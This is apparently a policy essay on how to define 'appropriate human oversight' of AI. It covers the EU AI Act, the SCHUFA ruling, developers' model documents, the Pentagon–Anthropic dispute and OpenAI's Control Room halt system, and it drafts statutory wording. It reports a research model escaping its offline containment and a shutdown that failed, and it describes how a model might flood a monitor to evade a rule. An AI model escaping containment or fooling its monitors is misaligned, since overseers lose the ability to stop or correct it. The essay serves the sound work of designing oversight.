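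Having two people confirm a match "separately" helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if both are fooled by the same 20%, because those faces look almost identical, the pair will wrongly confirm 20% too. The second reviewer would then need different evidence, such as identity papers, rather than the same photograph. Article 14 also waives the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to arrest or deportation.

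None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new timetable the most important change in practice. Companies can use the extra time to consult the guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

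The Act's exclusions matter more for frontier AI than the delay does. Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them, so Article 14 will not apply to purely military targeting software. If a company sells the same system for civilian work, the Act covers that work. Article 14 also does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, when several of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. In military use and pre-market testing, human oversight depends largely on what developers and their customers promise.

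### When a person's approval does not count

Article 14 does not specify how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as theirs. The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to answering this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company cited trade secrecy and described its method only in general terms.

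EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted, applicants could demand an explanation from the bank but not from SCHUFA, and the bank did not know how the score worked.

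Under the SCHUFA test, a decision can count as automated even if a person signed it, whereas under the Geneva definition any approval by an officer takes a strike outside paragraph 25. A drafter could use the SCHUFA test in any rule that depends on whether a person made the decision, and ask how far the outcome depended on the machine.

The test is also vague, because the court set no figure for "strongly". An employer who follows the ranking 95% of the time may be deferring to the software, or the ranking may simply be good. Planting errors in the ranking, as a test office could do with targeting staff, would help to show which. Critics of frontier developers may also be tempted to stretch the ruling too far. SCHUFA calculated a score for a named person, so its closest counterpart is the company that sells the recruitment software. The developer of the underlying model is a step further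 away and may not know that anyone is using the model to rank applicants.

### "Appropriate" oversight in the developers' own documents

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and uses it to train them. Under the January 2026 version, *Claude's new constitution*, a model should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives this priority to safety because a current model may be mistaken or have flawed values. The model can object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down.

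OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 revision, which has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to advocate compatible international approaches to "preserving human control", a phrase whose meaning arms negotiators in Geneva would dispute at length.

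The constitution and the Model Spec are mainly addressed to the model. A model that accepts oversight makes an overseer's job possible, but its good behaviour does not oblige anyone at the company to monitor it, and it could follow either document perfectly with nobody overseeing it.

The word "appropriate" also means something different here than in Geneva, where governments use "context-appropriate" to describe how much control an attack requires. In Anthropic's constitution, the word mainly distinguishes legitimate overseers from other people who might want to control the model. A thief who has copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, might try to retrain it, as might an employee acting without permission. A model that submitted to every such attempt would be dangerous. But if it could decide for itself which oversight was appropriate, it could also dismiss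 a shutdown order as inappropriate. The constitution reduces that risk by giving Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on safety and by warning the model against choosing another overseer for itself.

There is a good case for leaving room for judgement in such a document. Someone listing every legitimate form of oversight a few years ago might have described a person reading one model's answers, but would probably not have anticipated ten thousand agents working on a single problem. An exact rule can also be evaded. If it forbids a model to switch off a monitor, the model might flood the monitor with irrelevant text instead. And a rule can do harm in a case its drafters did not foresee. For example, a rule might require an agent to stop instantly when ordered to, even if it is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records.

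These arguments are strongest for a model, which must act in millions of situations that nobody can list in advance. They are weaker for a company, which employs a limited number of overseers, can plan their work, and gains from a lenient reading of its own duties. Governments that accept "context-appropriate" control are in the same position as the company. Article 14 is somewhat better than either, because it ties the amount of oversight to risk, autonomy and context, and lists abilities that an overseer needs in most cases.

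### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

A developer that wants to limit how armed forces use its models can write the limits into a contract. Anthropic did so with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, and a dispute over the limits went to court in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

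In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. On that day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

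The government argued that elected leaders and their officers should decide how the country fights, because they answer for it and a supplier does not. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, objected to terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires. He also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception, though an operation could fail while they waited for an answer.

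Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' failures. In a statement quoted by Built In, the company said that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them there would endanger American troops and civilians.

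On 27 August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process, and misused the law on supply-chain risks. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal and that Anthropic was fighting a separate designation in another court. The Pentagon may still choose other suppliers, and it planned to stop using Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

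The ruling was about punishment, so it did not settle which contract wording was better. "All lawful uses" restricts autonomous weapons very little, because no treaty bans them as such and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The buyer therefore has most of the power to interpret the limit. Anthropic's wording was stricter but also unclear. Suppose Claude compiles the radar drone's target profile a week before the mission. The drone is autonomous under the directive, but Claude selects nothing during the flight, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a use in "lethal autonomous warfare". The company's public phrase, "fully autonomous weapons", may be narrower still, since it could exclude weapons that an operator supervises.

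Anthropic also could not tell whether the Pentagon kept the promise. The court found that the restriction was purely contractual. The company could not enforce it by technical means, see what officers typed, or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. That undermines the fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but it also means that the protection depended on the Pentagon checking its own compliance.

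The government was right to object to asking permission by telephone, because an executive at an AI company would have neither the intelligence about the target nor the legal responsibility for the attack. The objection is much weaker against a limit that both sides agree on beforehand, because officers can plan around it as they do around a missile's range. Since Anthropic's stated concern was reliability, the contract could have said that Claude may not select or engage targets until tests in realistic conditions show an error rate that both sides accept. The Pentagon already evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for operations. But if the Pentagon objected to any limit set by a supplier, it would have refused that clause too.

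### What the 35-second halt covers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure is much easier to check than the word "appropriate". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. A job has to request permission whenever it needs the model to generate more output. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the servers that run the model refuse the job's next request. The delay arises because the servers store permissions for a short time instead of checking each request with Control Room, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

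If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default. The halt also works even if the researcher who wrote the job did not include a way to stop it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). So far, these are OpenAI's own claims about its system. An auditor could test them, timing the halt with a stopwatch, and a regulator could make it a duty for OpenAI to keep meeting the 35-second limit.

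But OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", which leaves out the time before that decision. An incident two months earlier shows how much can happen in that time. On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) notes that US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches at the time.

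If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt and Control Room had carried it out, the model would have been online for up to 18 minutes and 35 seconds. The 35 seconds would have been about 3% of that time, and a law that copied only OpenAI's number would regulate only that 3%. Detection takes up most of the rest, and it may get slower, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

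A large system can do a lot of work in 35 seconds. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. If a job of that size kept running for 35 seconds, its agents would work for about 97 hours in total.

Halting an agent also leaves the effects of its earlier actions in place. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of the documentation for its commercial interface, warns customers that "a stopped request does not undo earlier actions". The same is true in a laboratory, where ending an agent's output does not recall a password it has already sent to an outside server or close a program it has started on another computer.

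The figure covers research jobs, where OpenAI also relies on keeping models offline. Once employees use a model for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Public services run on a separate, more centralised system. OpenAI says it can already take those services down, but the 凤凰网 report gives no figure for how long that would take. A drafter who wants a comparable duty for released models would have to ask for it explicitly.

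### Filling in the blanks

An oversight duty should specify who oversees the model, what they can see, how quickly they must act and what they can stop. The table shows how fully three of the existing texts specify these points.

| | Who | Information | Time | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14, with Article 26 | Competent people whom the deployer assigns | Enough to understand, monitor and interpret the system | None given | Override a result or stop the system |
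| Anthropic's constitution | Ultimately, Anthropic's official processes | The model should be open with them | None given | Correct, retrain or shut down the model |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Staff and monitoring software | Alerts about the model's reasoning and actions | 35 seconds after the decision | Stop or pause a research job |

For a laboratory that runs frontier models as agents, a legislature could replace "appropriate human oversight" with something like this:

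> 1. The developer must keep a trained overseer on duty day and night while a covered model has access to tools. The overseer must not report to the team running the job.
> 2. The overseer must have a record, which the model cannot alter, of the job's instructions, permissions and actions.
> 3. The developer must alert the overseer within 15 minutes of any action outside the job's written permissions. If the overseer does not clear the alert within five minutes, the job must stop automatically.
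> 4. The overseer may stop any job without asking anyone. The model's output must end within one minute of the order, and the developer must then find and end any programs that the job has started elsewhere.

The times are examples, and a regulator should be able to change them. Under this clause, the September run would have ended after at most 21 minutes instead of nearly three hours if the automatic stop had worked. The stop failed in September, so the clause also needs to require tests of it.

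A laboratory that starts 20,000 jobs a day and has false alarms on 0.5% of them would have 100 false alerts to review. At five minutes each, they would take one person more than eight hours, and whenever several arrived together, the automatic stop would halt some harmless jobs. The company could hire more overseers or improve its monitor, but making the monitor less sensitive would cost less. Monitoring is already expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20% during development.

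### Complying on paper

Under the original phrase, a company can comply just by appointing a head of oversight, adopting a policy that employees may halt any model in an emergency, and showing the board a quarterly chart. Even if nobody ever opens a log, the company can say this level of oversight was appropriate to the risk as it understood it.

The longer clause makes this harder but does not prevent it. The company could write permissions so broad, such as "any tool reasonably necessary for the task", that no action falls outside them and the monitor never raises an alert. It could give the overseer a complete record that, at ten million lines, is too long to read. It could let the overseer clear fifty alerts with one click, and the log would still show a decision on each within five minutes. After a stop, the team could restart the same job under a new number. An overseer with the power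 to stop any job may hesitate to use it if the last person who did so delayed training by a week and then lost their bonus.

A legislature can deal with some of this in the text of the law, by requiring that an agent's permissions list the systems and outside addresses it may use for a job, and by forbidding a restart until the overseer has recorded what went wrong. The rest needs testing, and the commentator Goryachev suggests asking a company who may stop an agent outside business hours and on what date it last tried the procedure from start to finish. Goryachev thinks many firms could point to a policy but couldn't say when they last tried it.

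A regulator should go further and choose the date itself. An auditor would have an agent take a harmless but forbidden action, such as contacting a server the auditor controls, on a night the company does not know in advance, and would time how long the company takes to end the job. This would test the monitor, the overseer and the halt together. A company would fail if its permissions were so broad that no alert went off, or if its overseer cleared every alert without reading it.
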